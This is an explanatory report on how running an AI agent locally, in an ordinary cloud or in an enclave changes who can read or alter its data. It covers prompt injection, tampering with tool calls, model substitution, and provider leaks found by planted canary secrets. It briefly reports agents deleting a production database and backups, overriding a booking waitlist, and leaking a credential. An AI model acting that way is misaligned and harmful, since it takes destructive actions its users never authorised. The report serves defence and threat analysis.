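# How on-device, cloud and enclave execution change the threat model for AI agents

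## The parts of an agent and who can reach them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and acting on the results with little human input. People use agents to write code, sort mail, book appointments and handle payments. An agent can run on the user's own hardware, on a provider's ordinary cloud servers, or on cloud servers with an enclave, a part of a processor or a virtual machine that hardware shields from the machine's owner. That choice affects who can read the agent's data, who can change what it does, and who can notice its misuse. Security engineers describe this in a threat model, which states what needs protecting, from whom, and what those adversaries can do.

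The developer trains the model, the provider offers it as a service, and the host owns the machines it runs on. These roles may belong to one, two or three companies.

### Parts and functions

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it on an input is called inference. Weights cannot open a file or send a message. The harness does that. It is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input and runs the tool calls the model outputs. It usually also manages the agent's memory (notes and past conversations) and its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other services). The last part is the tools themselves, such as a browser, a mail account or a company's finance system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication by six cyber-security agencies from five countries,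 gives a similar list: model, tools, external data, memory and planning workflows.

Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, divide an agent by function instead, into five layers:

- Perception: taking in the user's message, documents and the results of tools.
- Planning: the model works out what to do next.
- Memory: everything from the current input to records of earlier sessions.
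- Action: tool calls, through which the agent affects the world.
- Coordination: messages to and from other agents.

The layers help in tracing a request, because data passes through them in a recognisable order. To work out who can get at the data, it is more useful to look at the parts, because each part sits on a particular machine, while a layer can span more than one. In the perception layer, for instance, the harness gathers the input on one machine and the model may process it on another.

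Engineers can also separate the parts of an agent. Anthropic first built its hosted agent service with everything in one container (an isolated software environment), so any code the model wrote ran alongside the credentials. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company then split the agent into a session log, a harness and a sandbox where code runs, each replaceable without changing the others. Credentials for outside services are now kept in a separate vault. A proxy fetches them when a tool needs them, and neither the harness nor the sandbox ever handles them.

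### Three placements and their hybrids

An agent's placement is where each of these parts runs. The user's own hardware includes laptops and phones, as well as servers that a company owns and operates. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* supports grouping them because in both cases the customer takes over decisions about trust that a cloud provider used to make. An employee may see it differently, since the company's administrators are then in the position of a cloud host's staff. The model on such hardware is usually open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

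In an ordinary cloud, encryption protects a request on its way to the server and perhaps on disk, but the server has to decrypt it for the model to process it. An enclave decrypts the request only inside its shielded area, and the user's device can first check a hardware-signed statement of which code is running there.

Most real agents mix these, so a buyer learns little from the word "local". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "runs locally", according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, but it sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network because the model is in the cloud. Anthropic keeps this data for 30 days under standard commercial terms, or for five years if a consumer lets the company train on it. The program also stores session transcripts on the user's laptop in plain text, for 30 days by default. Choosing a different cloud company does not always change where the data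 goes, since requests made through Microsoft's Foundry service go to Anthropic's infrastructure.

OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, has the same structure. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies. Nearly everything was in one hidden folder: keys for the model provider, logins for messaging services, memory notes, uploaded files, and the full history of conversations and tool use. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, describe how OpenClaw loads its memory files into the model's input at every session. If it uses a cloud model such as Claude or Gemini, the memory is therefore sent to the cloud each time, and the copy on disk is an extra place to steal it from. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious agent tools, notes that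 memory, documents and credentials often sit in the device's file system whether the model is local or remote.

A second kind of hybrid reverses this arrangement. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced self-hosted sandboxes, which keep tools and files on the customer's infrastructure while the loop that manages the agent stays on Anthropic's. Information the model needs from the files still leaves the customer's infrastructure, because the model has to receive a tool's result before it can plan the next step.

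Perplexity, an AI search company, splits an agent's work between two models. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that a large cloud model breaks the task into pieces and hands those involving private files to a smaller model on the user's Mac. Before anything goes to the cloud, a classifier on the Mac looks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets, and the user decides what happens to anything it flags. This could keep a lot of data on the Mac, but it depends on the cloud model assigning the pieces correctly and the classifier recognising sensitive data. A confidential sales forecast may contain no names or account numbers, so its safety depends mostly on the cloud model assigning that file to the local model. *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a mode Perplexity added in October 2026, in which both the model and the agent run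 entirely on the Mac and data goes to the cloud only with the user's approval.

Enclaves make further mixtures possible. A provider might run the model in an enclave but leave the harness on an ordinary server, where the prompts would be readable just before they reach the model. Forough and colleagues warn that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the rest.

### Who might attack

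Ten kinds of people matter for the comparison.

- A network observer, such as the operator of a wireless network, sees encrypted traffic go past, including its size and timing.
- Another customer on the same machine shares hardware with the agent and may pick up traces of its work.
- The host's staff control the machine, and can read or change any memory that hardware does not protect.
- The provider receives prompts as a normal part of the service, and its own policies govern what it does with them.
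- An intruder at the provider gets whatever the hijacked account or server could reach, and no policy binds them.
- A state with legal powers can order a company to hand over what it holds.
- Whoever controls malware on the device can usually read what the user can read, including an agent's folder of keys and transcripts.
- A person with physical access may be a thief, a repairer or a colleague.
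- The author of hostile content has no access to any of the machines, and plants instructions in a mail or web page for the agent to follow (prompt injection).
- The user may be the problem, and set the agent to fraud or break-ins.

Forough and colleagues use four classes of attacker: an external attacker, a compromised fellow customer, a malicious infrastructure operator and a compromised agent. Their infrastructure operator combines several entries from the list above. That makes sense for hardware protection, since an enclave is meant to stop anyone who controls the server, whatever their motive. The distinctions matter more when comparing placements. For example, a contract can restrain a provider but not an intruder, and a promise to delete prompts limits what a court can later obtain but not what staff can see while the request is running. A compromised agent is better treated as the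 result of an attack than as a separate class of attacker, since somebody on the list had to compromise it.

### Three harms

Exposure means someone reads data the user did not mean them to read. Tampering means someone changes the model, the harness, the input or the output without the user noticing. The third harm, loss of provider oversight, means the provider can no longer notice and stop misuse or misbehaviour of its model.

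The third, the provider's ability to spot a criminal customer, is easy to overlook because most security work leaves it out. Forough and colleagues define nine security goals, including the confidentiality of inputs and memory and the integrity of tool calls, but none concerns this ability. It also conflicts with the first, because the same access to prompts that lets a provider catch a dishonest user puts an honest user's privacy at risk. Moving the agent to the user's own hardware removes both the privacy risk and the provider's ability to catch misuse. Microsoft points out that systems disconnected from the cloud cannot rely on it for live detection, policy updates or revocation.

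### Why agents raise the stakes

All three harms exist for a chatbot, but an agent makes them worse, first because it stores more. Someone who reads an agent's memory may get months of mail, documents and habits that the user never typed in, much of it about other people, while a single chatbot conversation contains what the user chose to type that day.

An attacker who can read an agent's credentials can use them to act. Guidance from six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them badly. It also gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and finance. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal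 because a trusted agent carried out these actions.

Some agent actions cannot be undone. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misread a routine task and wiped the live database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a less serious case, in which an assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and took another customer off a waiting list, which it could not reverse. NDTV reported that the user was running OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude, so this too was a separate harness calling a cloud model. Neither case involved an attacker, but someone who tampered with an agent's instructions could cause similar harm, and there would be little time to intervene.

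### One expense claim, followed through

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to claim the costs of a trip to Berlin. The assistant can read the employee's mail and file claims in the company's finance system. The harness combines the request with stored facts, such as the employee's cost centre and bank details, and passes all this to the model. The model replies with a tool call to search the mail for receipts. The harness logs in to the mail service, fetches a hotel bill and two taxi receipts, and adds them to the model's next input. The model drafts the claim, the harness submits it, and an approval agent in the finance department picks it up. Finally, the harness records the whole exchange.

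The table shows which parties hold readable data at each step. "Cloud" covers the provider and the host, and therefore also their staff, an intruder, or a state with a court order. The enclave column applies when the model and the harness both run inside the enclave, the record is encrypted with a key only the enclave can use, and the hardware works as intended.

| Step (layer) | All on own hardware | Harness on laptop, model in ordinary cloud | All in ordinary cloud | Harness and model in enclave |
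|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine request and stored facts (perception, memory) | User's machine | Laptop | Cloud | Enclave |
| Choose to search the mail (planning) | User's machine | Cloud | Cloud | Enclave |
| Fetch receipts (action) | User's machine, mail service | Laptop, mail service | Cloud, mail service | Enclave, mail service |
| Read receipts and draft claim (perception, planning) | User's machine | Cloud | Cloud | Enclave |
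| Submit claim (action) | User's machine, finance system | Laptop, finance system | Cloud, finance system | Enclave, finance system |
| Pass claim to approval agent (coordination) | Finance system | Finance system | Finance system | Finance system |
| Keep a record (memory) | User's machine | Laptop, and cloud for its retention period | Cloud | Enclave |

The mail service and the finance system appear in every column because they hold the data under any placement. If the approval agent uses its own cloud model, another provider that the employee never chose also receives the claim. A hostile email can reach the assistant under all four placements, because the assistant's job includes reading mail.

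Many products use the arrangement in the second column. The mail password never leaves the laptop, so the cloud provider cannot log in to the mailbox, but it still receives the hotel bill and the bank details. The harness carries out the tool calls that the model returns, so anyone able to alter the model's output on the server could change the amount or the account number, and the laptop would submit the false claim with the employee's own login. Keeping credentials on the laptop stops others from copying them, but not from using them remotely. A check outside the model would help, and Microsoft recommends fixed rules that limit which actions may run and with what values, with separate approval for serious or irreversible actions.

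Now suppose the employee is the dishonest one and has the assistant forge a hotel bill. In the second and third columns, the provider can read the forgery and could in principle notice it. If the assistant runs on the employee's own hardware, no provider sees the forgery. An enclave also prevents the provider from seeing it, unless someone has built a check into the code that runs inside. In every case, the finance department still receives the bill and can phone the hotel to verify it.

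## Ordinary cloud inference: who can read and alter a request

When the assistant on the employee's laptop needs a cloud model to draft the Berlin claim, the harness puts its instructions, the hotel bill and the bank details into one message and sends it to the provider. Several parties can both read and change the message after it arrives.

### The path of a request

The connection normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS protects the request until it reaches the first server that has to read it. At a typical provider, this is a front-end server, which decrypts the request, checks the customer's API key and forwards the request to a model server. The provider may encrypt the request again before forwarding it. On the model server, the prompt and the answer are unencrypted in memory while the model runs. The size and timing of the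 encrypted packets can also reveal something about the contents.

An intruder on the model server can therefore read requests without access to stored logs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran models on the company's servers. The intruder could run code on one of those servers, and on November 8 could have watched users' requests as the server processed them. The intruder also retrieved the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system.

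Agents put more at risk here than chatbots do. The model retains no data between calls, so the harness usually sends the conversation so far with every new step. By the thirtieth step of a task, the server may have received a hotel bill from an early step nearly thirty times, and someone who can read requests for only a minute near the end can see most of the task's contents.

Providers may also keep copies of a request after answering it. They log requests to bill customers, find faults and monitor for misuse, and some keep samples for testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI, an inference provider, leaked such samples in 2026. The company had collected prompts sent to three models, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential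 for that repository into public code. Someone used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

### Counting the readers

A user who buys directly from a model's developer deals with one company, or two if the developer rents its machines. Using an AI assistant in another company's app can involve more, because many such apps buy inference from a specialist. According to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026), a breach at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some users' conversations with the assistant in Notion, a workspace app. Those users had decided to trust Notion, and many had probably never heard of Fireworks.

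A router such as OpenRouter adds another company between the customer and the model. It gives customers a single connection to many models and forwards each request to one of a pool of providers. Some providers are resellers, which pass the request on to whoever runs the model. TLS protects each connection separately, so every company along the way decrypts the request before forwarding it.

| Route | Companies that can read the request |
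|---|---|
| Developer's own service, own machines | 1: developer |
| Developer's own service, rented machines | 2: developer, host |
| App that buys inference from a provider on rented machines | 3: app maker, provider, host |
| Router to a provider on rented machines | 3: router, provider, host |
| Router to a reseller, then to a provider on rented machines | 4: router, reseller, provider, host |

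These are minimum counts. Each company may suffer a break-in, must obey the courts of at least one country, and has staff who may have access. The harness on the laptop connects only to the first company in the chain and cannot directly observe the others.

### Zero data retention

Many providers offer business customers zero data retention (ZDR). The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) defines it as a promise not to routinely store prompts and responses after a request has been processed. The promise doesn't cover the period when the server is processing the request, and "routinely" allows exceptions, such as retention for safety monitoring.

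A zero-data-retention (ZDR) promise also binds only the company that makes it. OpenRouter customers can restrict their requests to endpoints with ZDR status, where an endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. By default, requests may also go to providers that store data. The anoni.net community points out that customers who switch off training avoid providers that train on prompts, but their prompts may still go to providers that store them.

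A user cannot check whether a provider honours a zero data retention (ZDR) promise, because the answer looks the same whether the server deleted the prompt or saved it. A contract gives the customer grounds to sue after a leak is discovered. An outside auditor can inspect particular systems at a particular time, which is better, but the customer still relies on what the provider shows the auditor. Verification is harder when a router sits between the user and the provider. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), a German blog post, describes ZDR as a promise from the last station in the chain to the first, which neither can verify without great effort.

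### When a court wants the logs

Zero retention, if a provider honours it, protects against at least one adversary, a state with legal powers. A copyright case showed this in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves and that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days.

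The order covered the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT, and companies that used OpenAI's API under standard terms. It did not cover customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI explained that it had never stored their prompts, so there was nothing to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities were also exempt.

OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule, but it kept a limited set of data from April to September that it had already set aside. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

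None of the affected users was a party to the case. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 had relied on a stated policy that a court overrode for four months, for reasons unrelated to them. A short retention period reduces how much data a court can reach, but only data the provider never stored is safe from a preservation order.

### Two million planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an outside test of whether providers keep prompts private. Between July and November 2026, a team at Dragos, an industrial security company where HD Moore is chief research officer, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own fake secrets, known as canary tokens: web links, internet names, and access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

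The keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts in which AWS logged every action. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that their use is strong evidence of a leak because each secret existed in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt or a copy. Dragos could then look up the prompt's model, router and privacy setting. If many leaked prompts went through different routers to the same provider, suspicion falls on the provider.

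The team also tried to map the chains with a method similar to traceroute, a standard tool that lists the machines between two points on a network. They traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system they could not identify.

#### Break-ins at three providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys, including every key that Dragos sent to that provider during a few short periods. Some of these keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation and that nobody has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is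 right, no retention setting could have protected those requests, because the attackers copied them before the provider would have applied the setting.

Some of the stolen requests at the other two providers carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

The attackers tested some of the keys they found within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create new users to keep their access. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, since secrets from both turned up together on a single rented server. Dragos is almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, which the providers were processing alongside the bait (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

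Real agent traffic contains similar secrets. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* observes that an agent reading a configuration file also reads any password in it. The harness then sends that password to the model with everything else, though the user may never have decided to share it.

#### Sellers who logged prompts

Prompts have also leaked without a break-in. On one inference marketplace that sends requests to the cheapest seller, some sellers offered models at the lowest price and logged the prompts they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), one of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. That person also tested an AWS key that had come through another routing service, which had been forwarding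 some traffic to the marketplace without telling its customers. The service's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

In terms of the threat model, these sellers are providers. The customers had, without knowing it, hired the people who robbed them.

#### A laboratory that opened the links

Dragos also reported on an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory. According to The Hacker News, from July to October the laboratory's systems visited the planted links in over half of the prompts Dragos sent to the laboratory's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Prompts sent to American hosts that resold the laboratory's models triggered the same automated visits, so using an American host did not keep the prompts from reaching the laboratory.

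In one case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, published a notice on November 24 in response to OpenRouter's findings. It said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from ZDR requests. MiniMax said it had switched the mechanism off on the paths it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. Apart from the visits to the links, it said it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

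If the unnamed laboratory kept a log of this sort, the log could explain the Feishu posting even if the laboratory never stored the whole prompt. That would be a smaller leak than Dragos inferred, but keeping the log would still break a promise not to retain data, and a private link to a document can be the most sensitive part of a prompt.

Companies that resold MiniMax's models gave their customers different levels of warning. Atlas Cloud advised users of three models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. StreamLake told customers that a configuration error might have let third parties access or keep the contents of requests to two MiniMax endpoints before October 22.

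### OpenRouter's response and the limits of the study

OpenRouter acted three days after Dragos published. It said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its platform, taken ZDR status away from 125 endpoints (some only as a precaution) and notified all customers who might be affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

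The company is now adapting the canary method to run its own checks, and is examining network paths for providers that forward requests to others. Endpoints must pass validation before they regain ZDR status. These changes are an improvement, but they also suggest that before November, OpenRouter's ZDR label relied largely on providers' own claims.

OpenRouter lists public notices from Novita, Together AI and Phala (whose breach involved enclaves), but says that not every affected provider has published one. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three companies it meant or said whether they are the same three, so a customer who bought inference elsewhere can't use the findings to check their own supplier.

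A planted secret also catches only people who use it. Someone who reads prompts, stores them or trains a model on them leaves no trace in an empty AWS account. The three break-ins are therefore a minimum count of misuse, and a provider whose planted secrets were never used may still be storing prompts.

Above all, the study gives little evidence about the services that the largest American laboratories run themselves. The break-ins were at hosting providers, and the other leaks involved marketplace sellers, a router and a Chinese laboratory. The Hacker News mentions one large US provider that was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services normally open links, so this is weak evidence of a leak, although the provider evidently kept the link for that long.

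Dragos recommends running models on one's own hardware where that is affordable, and otherwise buying directly from a first-tier provider. It advises customers who use a router to choose the providers behind it themselves and to avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly makes sense because fewer companies handle the request, though the canaries could not measure how well the largest laboratories protect prompts internally. Dragos suggests that developers plant canary credentials in their own agents' traffic and treat any use of one as an incident. This gives a customer some chance of learning about a theft that the provider has missed.

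### A different model from the one advertised

Anyone who decrypts a request to pass it on can also change it. Dragos found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (words or parts of words) to every prompt. Such text might be a harmless instruction or might steer the model's answers, and the customer sees only the answer.

A provider can also change the model without altering the prompt. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider advertises and bills for one model but secretly runs another. The motive is usually to save money. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama family came in versions with 405 billion and 70 billion weights, and the smaller one is far cheaper to run. A less obvious way to save is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. Many providers use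 quantization openly, but it is deceptive when the customer has paid for the full-precision model.

A weaker model gives someone chatting somewhat worse answers, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and small differences add up. If a model chooses correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it gets through 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 97%, that falls to about 22%. The substitute may also have had different safety training, so if a company tested its agent's resistance to prompt injection on the original model, the results may not apply.

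A user can test whether a service runs the advertised model by sending the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of that model, then comparing the two sets of answers statistically. The comparison needs fewer prompts if the service also returns token probabilities, but many services don't. Asking the model for its name is less reliable, because models often get it wrong and the provider can tell the model what to answer.

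*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) develops a low-cost test for relays, which are services that forward requests. The test builds a fingerprint of the claimed model from a reference endpoint, then checks whether the relay's answers are consistent with it. It also tries to identify which model is answering, and to estimate what share of requests a relay diverts when it substitutes only some answers. The main benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families and includes swaps between models of the same family, which are harder to spot than swaps between families.

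A relay that diverts only some requests to another model is harder to detect with a small test. If it diverts 5% of requests and a customer sends 20 test prompts, there is about a 36% chance that all 20 go to the genuine model. Even if one is diverted, a single odd answer is weak evidence, because the genuine model's answers vary too. Thousands of prompts would make the difference measurable, but they cost more to send.

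Outside tests can therefore catch a relay that always serves a different model, and can probably estimate the share of requests affected if it does so only some of the time. Lightly quantized copies are harder to detect because their answers are so similar to the original's. Cai and colleagues also consider providers that treat test questions differently from ordinary traffic, in which case a good result is weak evidence of the service customers actually get. All these methods need a trustworthy reference, such as the developer's own service for a relay, or a copy on the customer's own machine for an open-weight model. A closed model that only its developer runs has no independent copy to compare with.

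### Altered tool calls

For an agent, the model's answer is the most dangerous thing to alter, because the harness acts on the tool calls in it. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and the values to use. A router between the model and the harness handles this text unencrypted, so it could change the account number in the Berlin claim, as could someone on the model server.

TLS does not prevent a router or reseller from altering the provider's answer, because it only assures the harness that nobody altered the message after it left the router. Preventing this would require the provider to sign each answer and the harness to check the signature, but model services don't generally offer signed answers. Even if they did, the provider could sign an altered answer, so signatures would rule out tampering by the router and the reseller but not by the provider or the host.

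Fingerprint tests are of little use here because the relay may be calling exactly the model it advertises and changing only a few of the answers, which a statistical comparison of ordinary replies would not detect. The user might not notice either, since the relay can change the value in a tool call and leave the model's written explanation unchanged. The provider's own records would show the original answer, but a router's customer may not have access to them.

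Tampering can do more damage with a coding agent than with the expense assistant, because many of a coding agent's tool calls are commands that the harness runs on the user's computer. The fixed rules and approval steps that Microsoft recommends would help no matter which company did the tampering, provided they run on the user's side of the connection. For example, a rule that claims can be paid only into the account on file would stop the false claim without anyone having to review it.

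### The case for the cloud

People who don't want to trust a provider can run the software themselves, but many do so insecurely. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the open internet, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a basic login check. The survey counted only exposed systems, so it can't show what share of all private installations is exposed. But in tens of thousands of cases, whoever set up the server left out a login check, which any commercial provider needs in order to bill its customers.

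Patching is also easier for a provider with full-time staff. By the time NEAR AI published its account, the day after the November 8 intrusion, it had closed the access, replaced the affected credentials and fixed the flaw. Its customers didn't have to install anything, whereas anyone running SGLang on their own server had to learn of such a flaw and apply the fix themselves. But professional staff can miss a breach, as those at the three providers in the Dragos study did. The quality of the provider probably matters more than whether it is a cloud.

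Central records help after something has gone wrong. OpenRouter could notify affected customers because it could identify them. Dragos learned of the canary key thefts from AWS's records of who had used the keys. A person whose laptop leaks a key often has no comparable record, and malware on the laptop could erase one.

Finally, the user of a cloud model has no model files on the device. The user therefore doesn't have to judge whether a downloaded file is genuine, and a thief who takes the laptop doesn't get the model. The developer controls the weights and can correct or withdraw a faulty model for everyone at once. This central control also means that one intruder or bad update can affect every customer on the same day.

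## Running the agent on the user's own hardware

Companies and private users can keep their data from most of the parties that could read it in a cloud chain by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves. In the Berlin example, the hotel bill and the bank details would then never reach a model provider. How well this works depends on which models fit on the machine. The user also takes over security work that a provider would otherwise do.

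### What fits in memory

Memory is the main limit on running a model on the user's own hardware. For the model to run at a useful speed, its weights must be in memory that the chip doing the calculations can read quickly. On most PCs this is the graphics card's own memory, while recent Macs have one pool that all their chips share. The space needed, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, but 13.5 GB after quantization to 4 bits.

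*Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) gives rough estimates of how much graphics card memory a model needs. A card with 8 GB of memory holds a model with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a 24 GB card holds one with 32 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. A model with 70 billion weights needs at least 48 GB.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token. This makes them fast, but every group still has to be in memory. *Picking an MoE Model for a 24GB Mac with MLX* (Owen, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model with 35 billion weights that uses about 3 billion per token. Its 4-bit file is 20.4 GB, which fits on a Mac with 32 GB of memory but is too large for one with 24 GB, because other software needs some of that memory. Google's Gemma 4 26B, at about 15 GB, fits on the 24 GB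 Mac.

An agent also needs memory for its input, which grows with every step. For long inputs on a 24 GB Mac, Owen recommends gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that takes up only 12.1 GB. A user with a long-running agent may therefore have to choose a weaker model than the machine could otherwise hold.

The strongest open-weight models are far too big for any of these machines. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, it would take about 550 GB of memory, as much as 23 of the 24 GB cards have. A company can buy a server with that much memory, but hardly anyone has one at home.

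### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually express the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score. By this measure, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models in the first part of 2026. The difference in scores was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

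How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The lag is longer in cyber-security, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Date of figure | Comparison with the best closed models | Lag |
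|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Models that fit on one top gaming card (Epoch AI) | 6 to 12 months |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | about 4 months |
| September 2026 | Open models, length of task (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber-security (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability (Raschka) | 93 days |
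| December 3, 2026 | Ergo, general ability (Raschka) | 177 days |

These figures may be too favourable to open models. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the post also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

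Only the top row of the table applies directly to laptops, and it is more than a year old. Epoch AI warned at the time that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag could be longer.

Reports from individual users are mixed. *Running local models is good now* (Boykis, 2026) estimates that Gemma 4 26B, used as a coding agent on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB, reached about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the leading models. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes a graphics card that paid for itself within two or three months in a small software business. But Ellis would not leave the model unsupervised, because it got stuck in loops and made things up, especially when quantized to fit a consumer card. *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (TerminalBytes, 2026) describes leaving a model unsupervised on a Mac Studio to summarise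 news and file scanned documents.

Benchmarks can miss failures that matter a lot in an agent. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines, beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding tests. But in the first independent test on real coding work, it read the code and never edited a file, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026).

A model that fits on a good laptop can probably find three receipts and fill in a form, but it usually can't complete a coding job of several hours. Many users will therefore keep a cloud model for hard tasks, which returns them to a hybrid arrangement.

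### What leaves the threat model and what enters it

When the model runs on the user's machine, no provider, router or reseller can read a prompt or change a tool call on its way back. No outside company has logs that an intruder could steal or a court could order it to preserve. A network observer no longer sees the model's traffic. The thefts that Dragos found at hosting companies could not have reached prompts that stayed on the user's machine.

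Some adversaries remain. The mail service and the finance system still hold their data, and a search company still sees what the agent searches for. A state can seize the laptop or order its owner to hand over files, though the owner will usually know.

A user who runs an agent on their own hardware is responsible for installing updates, closing network ports and deciding whether a downloaded model is genuine. Microsoft recommends that customers let a local system handle weights, keys or data only after getting evidence that the machine and its software are in an approved state, and separate evidence that the model and other components came from a trusted source. Both are needed because either the machine or the model can be compromised while the other is sound. Few private users can check either thoroughly, and no provider watches for misuse.

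Users also need to check that the model is local. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, can also pass requests to models in Ollama's cloud. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that in a November scan, the security company Rapid7 found at least one of these cloud models listed on 79% of the exposed Ollama servers it examined. A listing does not prove that anyone used the model, but a user who selects a cloud model by mistake sends the prompt to another company while believing it stays on their own hardware. Ollama has a setting that turns the cloud functions off.

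### Files on the disk

An agent harness running on a laptop stores transcripts, memory files and keys there, even if the model runs in the cloud. Moving the model onto the laptop removes the provider's copy of the conversation and the need for a provider key. It doesn't protect the other files and credentials on the laptop, including the login for the user's email.

Malware that runs under the user's account can open all of these without exploiting a flaw in the agent. Criminals already sell programs called infostealers, which search a computer for passwords and send them to the attacker. The security company Adversa AI points out that OpenClaw stores credentials in plain text and predicts that OpenClaw's folder will become a standard target for infostealers.

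Disk encryption protects the files on a laptop stolen while switched off. Once the user has logged in, the programs they run can read those files, and so can malware. The operating system's password store is safer than a text file, but attackers target it too. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, lists data from Keychain, Apple's password store, among the targets of malicious OpenClaw add-ons.

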